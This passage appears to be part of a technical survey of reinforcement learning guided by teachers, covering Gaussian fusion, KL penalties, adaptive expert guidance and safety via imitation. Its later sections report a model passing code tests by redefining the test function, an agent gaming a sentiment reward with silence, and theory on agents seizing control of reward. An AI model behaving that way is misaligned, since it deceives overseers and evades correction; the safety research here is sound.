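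The derivation is the same as for the product rule, and it also assumes a uniform prior and independent sources. Independence is doubtful here because the policy learns from actions that the controller helped choose.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of the two variances. To estimate the policy's variance, Rana and colleagues trained ten networks and pooled their outputs. If five networks output 0.5 and five output 1.1, the pooled mean is 0.8 and the variance is at least 0.09, however small each network's own variance is. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in new ones, where the higher variance shifts control back to the controller.

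A hand-written controller always gives the same output for the same input, so it has no natural variance. Rana and colleagues simulated noise in its sensors and measured how much its output changed. They also set a minimum standard deviation, which usually determined the result, so the controller's weight was mostly chosen by hand. For actions between −1 and 1, a minimum of 0.5 to 1 worked best. Much smaller values made the robot follow the controller so closely that it never learned from its own actions, while larger ones gave it too little guidance to learn at all.

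In a simulated navigation task, the learned policy ended up 116 percent better than the controller that had guided it. In a task where a seven-joint arm had to reach a point while staying easy to manoeuvre, the improvement was 282 percent. A rival method that penalised departures from the controller improved on it by 21 percent in navigation and learned nothing in the arm task. These figures are for the learned policy acting alone after training. Rana and colleagues also tested the fused version in new surroundings, including on physical robots:

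| Test | Controller alone | Learned policy alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated arenas, path efficiency (1 is best) | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| First office route, real robot | 274 seconds | Collision | 135 seconds |
| Second office route, real robot | 277 seconds | Collision | 117 seconds |
| Reaching a point, real arm | 98.2% success | 78.6% success | 98.2% success |

Gaussian fusion has a weakness that the product rule for separate actions does not share. Suppose one source gives a narrow Gaussian centred on −1, which steers a robot to the left of an obstacle, and the other gives an equally narrow one centred on +1, which steers it to the right. The fused Gaussian is centred on 0, so the robot drives into the obstacle, and its variance is half that of either source, which represents greater confidence. With three separate actions (left, straight on and right), combining two such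 sources would rule out straight on and leave left and right about equally likely. Rana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using distributions with several peaks.

### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

A robot with a continuous policy can use human corrections in a similar way. People who correct a robot seldom supply the exact best action, so *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) treats each correction as evidence that the best action lies in a set. In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the correction than to what the robot did. If the robot steers at 0.2 and the teacher corrects it to 0.6, the set is everything above 0.4. If the robot later tries 0.9 in the same state and the teacher corrects it to 0.7, everything above 0.8 is also excluded, leaving the range from 0.4 to 0.8.

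The robot then trains its network towards a target policy:

target(a) ∝ P(a fits the correction) × π(a)

This is Bayes' rule with the current policy π as the prior. The first factor falls off gradually at the edge of the set, because the teacher may be slightly wrong. In this method π comes from earlier corrections, not from rewards, but the formula would also allow a designer to start with a policy learned from reward.

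Li and colleagues tested two kinds of action set with a simulated teacher on four manipulation tasks. The first is a cone of actions pointing from the robot's action towards the correction, and the second is a ball around the correction. They compared both with a diffusion policy, a strong imitation method that treats each correction as the exact target.

| Average success rate | Cone | Ball | Exact target |
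|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate corrections | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Corrections with random noise | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Small nudges in the right direction | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last row shows what happens when the designer misjudges the kind of feedback. A ball contains the best action only if that action is near the correction, but a nudge gives only a direction, so the best action may lie outside the ball. Li and colleagues' convergence argument requires every set to contain at least one optimal action.

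### Penalising departure from a reference policy

The most common way to combine imitation with reward in large networks is a penalty in the training objective. For a single decision, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy π₀, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

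π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Rearranging this definition gives Q(a) = α log[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + α log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. Lin and colleagues' result for multi-step tasks has the same form.

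Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) point out in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* that this solution resembles a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and exp(Q/α) in place of the likelihood. But exp(Q/α) measures how valuable an action is, not the probability of any evidence. It also differs from the experience policy in the product rule, which measures how likely the action is to be the best.

The two rules can lead to very different behavior. Suppose π₀ turns left with probability 0.8, the left hallway is worth 5 points, and α is 1. The table shows how often the agent turns right under each rule.

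| What experience shows about the right hallway | Product rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 5.1 points, and 99 percent likely to be the better one | 96% | 22% |
| Worth 20 points with probability 0.29, otherwise 2 | 9% | 70% |

In the first row, turning right gains almost nothing, so the penalised agent mostly keeps to the reference policy. The second row is the earlier case of the unlikely but valuable shortcut, and only the penalised agent takes the shortcut's average of 7.2 points into account.

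The penalty stays the same however much evidence the agent gathers. After a million trips, the penalised agent in the first row would still turn right only 22 percent of the time, while an agent using the product rule would by then turn right every time. Lowering α to 0.01 would raise the penalised agent's rate to almost 100 percent. So if the reference policy is poor, someone has to reduce α during training, and a schedule that suits one task may not suit another.

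Watson and colleagues also run the formula backwards. If a cloned policy q is the best response to some reward, given a broad prior policy p, one such reward is

r(s,a) = α log[q(a|s)/p(a|s)]

If a porter turns left 71 percent of the time and the prior is 50 percent, the reward is 0.35α for turning left and −0.54α for turning right. An agent with no reward of its own can use this one to keep practising after it has cloned the teacher. In states the teacher never visited, q should equal the prior p and the reward should be zero, so the agent has reason to return to states the teacher did visit. This works only if the clone falls back on the prior in unfamiliar states.

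### What demonstrations save

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) works out how much practice such a penalty can save. The agent first clones the expert, then learns from reward with a penalty for departing from the clone. Let ε_E be how far the expert falls short of the best possible return, ε_RL how far the agent falls short of the best *penalised* return, and D the KL divergence of the expert from the clone, added up over an episode. The agent's final policy then falls short of the best possible return by at most

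ε_E + ε_RL + αD

The agent could have chosen the expert's own policy, whose penalised return is its ordinary return minus αD. The agent's penalised return is at most ε_RL below that, and removing the penalty can only raise the agent's return, so the agent's ordinary return is at most αD + ε_RL below the expert's.

A better clone allows a stronger penalty. D shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so α can grow in proportion to N without increasing the error. A stronger penalty also makes learning easier, because it leaves the agent fewer policies worth considering. The bound on the number of practice episodes needed to reach a final error of ε grows as 1/(Nε²), compared with 1/ε² without demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the bound.

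The result shows how the amount of practice needed scales, but not how many episodes a real robot would need, because the bound also contains the factor H⁶S³A² for S states, A actions and H steps. This factor is 16 billion for a task with ten states, four actions and ten steps. The theorem also requires the expert to be within ε/2 of optimal, so it explains how a good teacher saves time but not how an agent overtakes a mediocre one.

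The same analysis also applies when nobody can write down the reward. The agent first learns a policy by imitating the demonstrations. A person then compares pairs of attempts by this policy, and the agent fits a reward to those comparisons. Finally, the agent maximises the fitted reward, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. With enough comparisons and demonstrations, the number of practice episodes needed grows at the same rate as when the agent observes the true reward.

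These stages are a simplified version of how developers commonly fine-tune language models. The reference policy is the model after it has imitated written examples, and an action is the next word. In effect, the model receives the fitted reward minus α log(π/π₀) for each word. If the model makes a word ten times as likely as the reference model did, the penalty for that word is 2.3α. The penalty keeps the text close to what the reference model would write, but it doesn't ensure that the text is safe.

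### When a clone is falsely certain

In the theory for small tasks, the clone starts with one imaginary observation of each action, as the Bayesian clone of the porter did earlier. So in a state the expert never visited, it chooses each action with equal probability, and the penalty leaves the agent free to explore.

Neural networks, by contrast, can become more confident in states far from the demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to output a Gaussian over actions, with a mean and a variance for each state. The variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, because training only fits the network to the recorded states and doesn't constrain the variance elsewhere.

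The penalty turns this false certainty into a strong force. For Gaussians, the KL divergence contains the term

(m − m₀)² / (2v₀)

where m is the learner's mean action, and m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance of the reference policy. The pull towards the reference grows as 1/v₀. If an action is 0.5 away from the reference mean, the pull is 50α at a variance of 0.01 and 500α at 0.001. The learner is therefore dragged hardest towards the clone in exactly the states where the clone is guessing, and the updates can become too large for stable training.

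Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by giving a learner a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60 percent of the best performance and changing only the policy's variance. As they reduced the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the updates grew extremely large, and learning slowed or stopped.

They replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts the action in a new state from the demonstrated states most similar to it. The variance of its prediction is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them, so the learner stays close to the expert's actions near the demonstrations and is free to explore elsewhere.

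One test used a simulated five-fingered hand that had to unlatch and open a door. The learner had 25 demonstrations and received a reward only for success. With the Gaussian process as its reference, it reached a 90 percent success rate after 100,000 steps. AWAC, a leading earlier method, needed four times as many steps, and most other methods learned almost nothing.

A further experiment on the same task showed that the cause was a bad estimate of uncertainty, which made an otherwise good reference policy harmful. The learners' reference policies differed only in their variance and shared a mean taken from the Gaussian process, which opened the door about 80 percent of the time by itself. Learners given variances from neural networks never exceeded 20 percent success and eventually got worse, while success approached 100 percent with the Gaussian process variance.

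The simpler remedies failed. The networks in this comparison already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which limits the size of the pull, but the learner still needs the variance to rise in unfamiliar states. Ensembles of networks did not fix the problem either. This is a concern for Gaussian fusion, because Rana and colleagues rely on an ensemble to detect unfamiliar states. Their ensemble did this well enough in navigation and reaching, though they found that it underestimated uncertainty early in training.

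The Gaussian process also needed little data. In a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen demonstrations. However, the Gaussian process slows training. A round took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds with 15,000.

### Letting estimated values decide who acts

A penalty applies in every state, even where the demonstrations are irrelevant. Another approach keeps the teacher's policy separate from the learner's and chooses between them. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this with adaptive policy composition, which has one actor for each set of demonstrations and one that learns from scratch.

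Each demonstration-based actor uses a *normalizing flow*, a reversible network that turns random numbers into actions like those in the demonstrations. The flow stays fixed during practice, and the actor learns which numbers to feed it. This makes exploration efficient when the demonstrations suit the task. In theory the actor could produce any action, but in practice it has trouble departing from the demonstrated behavior when that behavior doesn't suit the task, so the method also needs an actor that doesn't use demonstrations.

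In state s, the agent picks actor l with probability

P(l|s) ∝ exp(V_l(s)/η)

where V_l(s) is the estimated return from letting that actor choose, and η controls how strongly the agent favours the higher estimate. If one actor's estimate is 10, the other's is 8 and η is 1, the agent picks the first 88 percent of the time. The formula contains no assumption about the teacher's reliability. It judges the teacher by results, one state at a time.

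A demonstration-based actor usually does better at first, so the agent could keep choosing it and never give the other one enough practice to catch up. Because the flows are reversible, the agent can work out which numbers would have led each actor to the action the agent just took, so all the actors can learn from every step, whichever one chose the action.

Rietz and colleagues first tested adaptive composition in a maze with four possible goals, giving the agent demonstrations for one goal when it had to reach another. The agent succeeded every time after about 500,000 steps, sooner than an agent learning from scratch. After 1.5 million steps, an agent that used only the flow succeeded 0 percent of the time, and one with an ordinary imitation penalty succeeded 7 percent of the time. When the demonstrations matched the goal, the agent that used only the flow learned fastest. Adaptive composition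 was slower because the agent first had to learn that the demonstrations were good.

In a car-racing game, the demonstrations came from a human driver who was well short of optimal.

| Method | Practice steps to reach the best score |
|---|---|
| Adaptive composition | About 30,000 |
| Imitation only where the learner's value estimates favour the driver's action | About 100,000 |
| Learning from scratch | About 250,000 |
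| Flow only | Never, and barely better than the driver |

The driver's recording added about 30,000 steps. The formula and the shared experience were both necessary. When Rietz and colleagues replaced the formula with a trained selector, the selector committed to the imitating actor too early. Without shared experience, the actor learning from scratch fell behind.

Each of these results is an average of only three runs. Computation grows with the number of actors, since each one trains separately. The method also relies on rewards to determine which actor is better. If every set of demonstrations leads away from the goal and the only reward is at the goal, the estimates may never show that the demonstrations are the problem.

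### Learning when to withdraw the expert

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents trust in the expert as a single number, the expert's share of control. It divides each episode into blocks, typically of 100 steps. At the start of each block, the expert takes control with a probability equal to its share; otherwise, the learner acts.

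The learner adjusts the expert's share the same way it adjusts its own policy, by following the gradient of the return. This gradient provably depends on how much more reward the expert's blocks yield than the learner's from the same starting states. The share rises while the expert's blocks yield more and falls once the learner's do. Switching between the policies at every step would make this comparison nearly useless, because the outcome of one action depends mostly on the actions that follow.

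To make the handover work, the learner imitates the expert's actions during the expert's blocks, so that it learns from that experience, and it is penalized for using the expert. Without the penalty, a learner that had only caught up with the expert would gain nothing by taking over, and the expert kept some control in 13 of 25 tasks. Too large a penalty removed the expert before it could help.

Other methods fix the teacher's influence in advance. Affinita and colleagues cite a language-model example, *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trains on a fixed ratio of recorded expert reasoning to the learner's own attempts. They did not test a language model themselves, but they tested fixed schedules for the expert's share and found that no single schedule worked well across their tasks.

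Twenty-five of those tasks were in continuous control and nine were in grid worlds. The experts were partly trained agents, existing policies and a planner with added noise, none of them human. In the control tasks, the typical learner took 4.8 million steps to reach 75 percent of the best final return, compared with 10.1 million for PPO, a standard method that learns from reward alone. The median speed-up on individual tasks was 2.55 times.

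In the grid worlds, cloning the expert first and then switching to PPO was faster than adaptive guidance, taking 4.3 million steps instead of 7.8 million. But its final return averaged 65 percent of the best method's, compared with 96 percent for adaptive guidance. Cloning collapsed on several of the largest grids, where the recordings covered too few of the states the learner later reached.

The share also depended on the expert's quality. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the expert planned with a model of the cart, and the experimenters tried increasingly inaccurate versions of that model. The learner stopped using the expert after 9.8 million steps when the model was perfect, and after 2.2 million when it was least accurate.

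A single share for the whole task is easy to learn, but it gives an expert who is excellent in corridors and very bad at doors the same weight in both places. Adaptive composition can vary the weight from state to state, but it needs accurate value estimates in every state.

An expert can help an agent learn even if the expert always fails. In a large, slippery version of Frozen Lake, the expert followed the shortest route, ignored the slipping, and fell into a hole every time. An agent trained with PPO alone never left the start. With adaptive guidance, the learner reached the goal in 98.5 percent of attempts, compared with 28 percent for a method that lets the expert act first in each episode and 0 percent for cloning followed by PPO. The only reward was at the goal, so the first successes probably came from episodes in which the expert set the general direction and the learner happened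 to avoid the holes.

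## Can closeness to an inferred human policy keep a capable agent safe?

Penalising an agent for departing from an imitated policy can speed up learning, and it might also keep the agent safe when the reward is flawed. Suppose the parcel robot earns a point for each delivery barcode it scans. The designers wanted deliveries, but the robot could earn far more by scanning the same barcode all day. A porter would never do that, so a robot that has to stay close to the porter's policy couldn't do it either. The porter doesn't need to be trustworthy in every way, as long as they avoid the outcomes the designers fear.

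The KL divergence looks well suited to limiting how far an agent departs from the inferred human policy. An agent that always does something this policy does with probability p diverges from it by at least ln(1/p) nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Making a one-in-a-million action certain therefore requires a divergence of at least 13.8 nats, and no finite limit allows the agent to take an action whose probability is zero. Other measures can be much more permissive. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 lets the agent move 10 percent of its probability to the highest-reward action, even if the person would never take it.

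In practice, the agent has only an estimate of the person's policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to this estimate is an unreliable safeguard for a capable agent, even if the estimate comes from ideal Bayesian reasoning and a great deal of data. They worry most about agents that get close to the maximum possible reward, because the surest way to keep a reward high may be to seize control of it and stop people from interfering. They therefore think a safeguard should at least keep the agent from reaching near-maximal reward.

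### Close to the estimate, far from the person

An example with two outcomes illustrates their first point. Suppose the porter never takes a loaded trolley down the stairs, but the robot's estimate of the porter gives this a 1 percent chance. The porter's divergence from the estimate is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the estimate is excellent by the usual standard. A robot that follows the estimate exactly has zero divergence from it, but it takes the stairs once in a hundred trips, so its divergence from the porter is infinite.

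The same construction works no matter how small the first two divergences have to be. Imitation learning makes KL(person ‖ estimate) small because the estimate has to give high probability to what the person did. But safety depends on KL(agent ‖ person), which can be arbitrarily large even when KL(person ‖ estimate) is small.

A reward maximiser can make this much worse. If the stairs are the quickest route, a robot with a budget of 1 nat can raise the probability of taking them from 1 percent to about 36 percent. With 4.6 nats, it can take them every time.

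### What a new event makes possible

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every policy a computer program can express. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−n, so simple policies start out more probable. The imitator watches a trusted person, updates the weights, and predicts the person's next action by averaging over all the policies. Its policy is written ξ.

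Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Suppose that after a history h, an event E happens for the first time. The agent maximises a utility function U, and v is any value below the best it could achieve. Then there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

The constant d covers the code for planning and is the same for every U and E. (The published bound divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports this version.) One bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence covers everything the agent will do from then on, so after an event that is easy to describe, the agent can pursue nearly maximal reward for the rest of its life while keeping the total divergence below a fixed and possibly small limit. This limit doesn't depend on how safely the person has behaved in the past.

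For every policy the imitator considers, the proof constructs a second policy that behaves identically until E happens and then maximises U. The second policy's program needs extra code to recognise E, compute U and search for a good enough policy. This adds at most Δ bits, so the second policy has at least 2^−Δ of the original's prior weight. The two policies make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data about the person before then can change that ratio. When E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total belief is therefore on policies that now maximise U. This means ξ gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximiser gives it, so the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

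The third term of Δ is the least intuitive. The search needs a stopping point, which the proof gives as the single number v·ξ(h). We can choose v to make this number simple, though this sacrifices some value. Getting within 1 percent of the best value takes about 7 bits, in addition to the bits that specify the number's order of magnitude.

A smaller example shows why the robot's divergence from the imitator doesn't keep growing with time. Suppose the fire alarm rings for the first time, and the imitator has no data on how the porter behaves afterwards. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to the porter turning at random and 0.001 to the porter always turning left. If the imitator considered only random turns, 100 left turns in a row by the robot would produce a divergence of 69 nats. Including the second hypothesis limits the divergence to 6.9 nats, even after a million left turns. After ten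 left turns the imitator gives the two hypotheses about equal probability, and after twenty it gives about 0.999 to the porter always turning left, so further left turns add almost nothing to the divergence.

More data about the person helps very little. Events that have already happened no longer count as new, so the next new event has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also imitate the person until such an event occurs, using none of its allowed divergence from the inferred human policy, and then use all of it.

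This last result has limited practical force because the simple event may be extremely far in the future. The proof uses events such as "it is now step T", and the next T with a very short description could come long after the robot has stopped working. Experience gives stronger support for the practical worry. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter new road conditions all the time.

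### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether any of this happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

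The reference policy was Mixtral. Fine-tuning usually applies a fixed penalty per token for diverging from the reference policy, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a setting that worked. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. So they built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit. The limit was 20 nats for three agents and 10 for four. The analysis leaves out one of those four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

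The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and gives a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget in the first few exchanges. After that, staying silent used almost none of it, because Mixtral also assigned a high probability to continued silence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that switch, and the agent was silent less consistently.

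GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the one with less optimisation.

| | Base model over 10 nats | Base model over 20 nats | 10 nats over 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 84.7% | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 71.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents more often. If divergence per token were the right measure of safety, both should have behaved more like the base model.

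The experiment supports the claim that an agent can diverge from an imitator once to start a simple pattern, then continue the pattern with little further divergence. It doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward tends to have a short description. Silence probably did earn the most reward here, but it would be simple even if it hadn't. The experiment also didn't involve an unprecedented event or a known human policy. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something the base model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real people than from Mixtral, but nobody measured how often real teachers do this.

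### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The proposed remedy keeps the penalty but replaces the imitator with one designed to underestimate the probability of every action. This imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022).

The imitator ranks the candidate policies by their current probability and keeps the n-th one if

w_n ≥ α (w_1 + … + w_n)

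where w_n is its probability and α is a small threshold. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the probability left over, the imitator asks the person to choose.

Suppose the robot has three candidate policies for the porter and α is 0.05, so it keeps them all:

| Policy | Left | Right | Stairs | Ask |
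|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, probability 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| B, probability 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| C, probability 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The ordinary average gives the stairs a 1 percent chance, which a reward maximiser could increase, but the pessimistic imitator gives them zero because A and B both rule them out. No finite budget allows the maximiser to raise that zero.

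The guarantee requires the person's true policy to be among the candidates. If its prior weight is w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true policy stays in the kept set forever. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any agent

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

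An agent that stays within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the person, which the ordinary estimate couldn't guarantee. After an unprecedented event, the predictions of the twins from the earlier proof differ from those of the other candidates, and this difference leads the imitator to ask the person.

The imitator asks less and less often as it learns. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

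|A| α^−3 (24/w + 12)

The bound is finite but enormous. With four actions, a prior weight of 0.001 for the true policy and a 1 percent risk of losing it, α is 10^−5 and the bound is about 10^20. A small simulation was far more encouraging. The imitator had 531,441 candidate policies for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times, or on roughly 4 percent of the 12,300 or so steps that needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The simulation met the assumption that the true policy is among the candidates, but a designer usually can't check that assumption.

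The query bound covers an imitator acting alone. An agent that also pursues reward may visit less familiar situations and need more help, and Cohen and colleagues don't prove a rate for that case. Long outputs are also difficult because the imitator may ask for help at any word. If the minimum probabilities add up to 0.99 at every word, it has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing a 500-word answer without asking.

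Nobody has tested the remedy on a large model, because computing the kept set exactly is intractable. A group of separately trained networks could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, since every network might miss the same possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a practical relative of the minimum rule. The algorithm draws a complete output from one of k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, it returns each output with the lowest probability any model assigns it, just as the pessimistic imitator does for a single action. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for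 the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. But the method needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same output, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. It also doesn't optimise a reward, so it replaces only the imitator.

### How much applies to present systems

No real model is a Solomonoff inductor. Cohen and colleagues treat it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that its failure is a reason to worry about models that come closer to it. Current networks may fail in the opposite way, since cloned policies can be falsely certain in unfamiliar states. If a network rules out an action without good reason, the agent can't amplify that action, but the network may also rule out the action a person would have taken.

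The bound on the whole lifetime is harder to dismiss, because small divergences add up. At 0.01 nats per word, the total over 100,000 words is 1,000 nats, enough to make almost any behaviour certain. But a lifetime limit tight enough to matter would severely restrict the agent. If Δ is 40 bits, a limit below Δ would let the agent settle fewer than 40 choices that the person would have made by tossing a coin. An agent that does much better than a person over a long career will need to settle more choices than that.

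In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter made a similar objection, that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results even when they couldn't produce the behaviour, and that they would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps. This is a fair complaint about any method based on closeness. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may limit superhuman performance, and they aim for an agent that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic.

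Their paper also describes the KL penalty as universal among leading language models, which is no longer true. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi have dropped the penalty against a reference model. Lambert and colleagues also dropped it for an agent that operates a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Developers now worry more about the model drifting from the slightly older copy that generates its training attempts. According to Lambert, this changed because rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, are harder to exploit than rewards from a model of human preferences.

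Models can still exploit automatic checks. In coding experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could pass by redefining the test function to always succeed. Without a penalty, the model did this in 49.8 percent of its responses under the prompt that matched its training. A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser also suppressed the cheating, but it preserved the gain in accuracy.

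In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did not find that adding a KL penalty improved performance, so their runs had none by default. They trained language models on scores from a small judge and evaluated them with a much stronger one. When the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's fell. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), another method did better than the KL penalty across several language-model tasks. It favours solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, on the grounds that reward models are more accurate there.

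None of these experiments tests the theorem, because none measures divergence from a trusted person or runs until an unprecedented event occurs. They suggest a more ordinary problem, which is that the penalty applies to every departure from the reference, useful or harmful. The agent may therefore still cheat if the penalty is weak, or fail to learn if it is strong.

### Staying safe by avoiding novelty

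*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent stay close to a human's policy at every step. The agent maximises reward freely in familiar situations and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar ones.

True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose. If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower the expected value of continuing to −1, the point at which the mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

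This design benefits from the same uncertainty that undermines the KL penalty. A Solomonoff-style agent can't rule out that a simple event it has never seen will change everything. A reward maximiser can amplify that doubt when the imitator has it, but in this design the doubt makes the maximiser stop. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the maximising part of the agent never triggers the event E before a mentor has. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time.

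To guard against more complex events, the agent needs a larger L, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The bound on how often it hands over to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids new events whether or not they are dangerous, including achievements beyond any mentor's ability. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

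All of these schemes need a mentor the agent can ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows that the agent can ask less often over time, even when some mistakes are permanent. If it can apply what it learns to similar states, both its average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and instead lets the agent decline to act and receive zero reward. The agent can still learn safely by starting from familiar inputs, although the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking.

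## What happens when the agent misjudges its teacher?

A teacher's answer helps an agent only if the agent interprets it correctly. Every method so far relies on assumptions to interpret the teacher, such as that the labels have a known reliability or that the teacher's mistakes are independent. Real teachers break these assumptions to some degree. The damage depends on which assumption fails and on whether the agent also receives rewards that could reveal the error.

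### Assuming the wrong reliability

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong estimates of the teacher's consistency in their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The simulated teacher labelled half of the agent's actions, and 80 percent of the labels were correct. The agent assumed a consistency of 0.55, 0.8 or 1. At 0.55, it learned about as slowly as an agent with no teacher. At 1, it learned faster than it did at the true value of 0.8.

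The result at 0.55 follows from the formula. A "right" label multiplies an action's odds by 4 if C is 0.8, but by only 1.2 if C is 0.55, so the agent needs about seven labels to raise the odds as much as one should have.

An agent that assumes its teacher's labels are perfect puts all its probability on the action with the highest net score, even if that score comes from a single label. The agent's own rewards can't then raise the other actions' probabilities above zero.

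Frequent labels probably explain why the agent's overconfidence did no harm. Suppose a mistaken "right" label commits the agent to a bad action. The agent repeats the action at every visit, the teacher labels half of the attempts, and four out of five labels are "wrong". The net score soon drops and the agent tries another action. Overconfidence leads to a few bad attempts but spares the agent a lot of exploration. But if the teacher comments once and leaves, the agent keeps the bad action permanently.

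Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are rare, but they still recommend the closest available overestimate. That advice suits a teacher who gives many labels better than one who gives few. If the assumed C is above 0.5 and below 1, and the teacher's errors are independent and make up less than half of the labels, the labels will eventually favour the best action even when the estimate is wrong. An underestimate therefore slows learning, while a large overestimate can make an early mistake very hard to undo.

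### Estimating reliability from data

Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to future work. The labels contain some information about C. If a teacher labels the same action twice, the two labels agree with probability C² + (1−C)². This probability is 68 percent whether C is 0.8 or 0.2, so agreement between labels can't distinguish a teacher who is usually right from one who is usually wrong.

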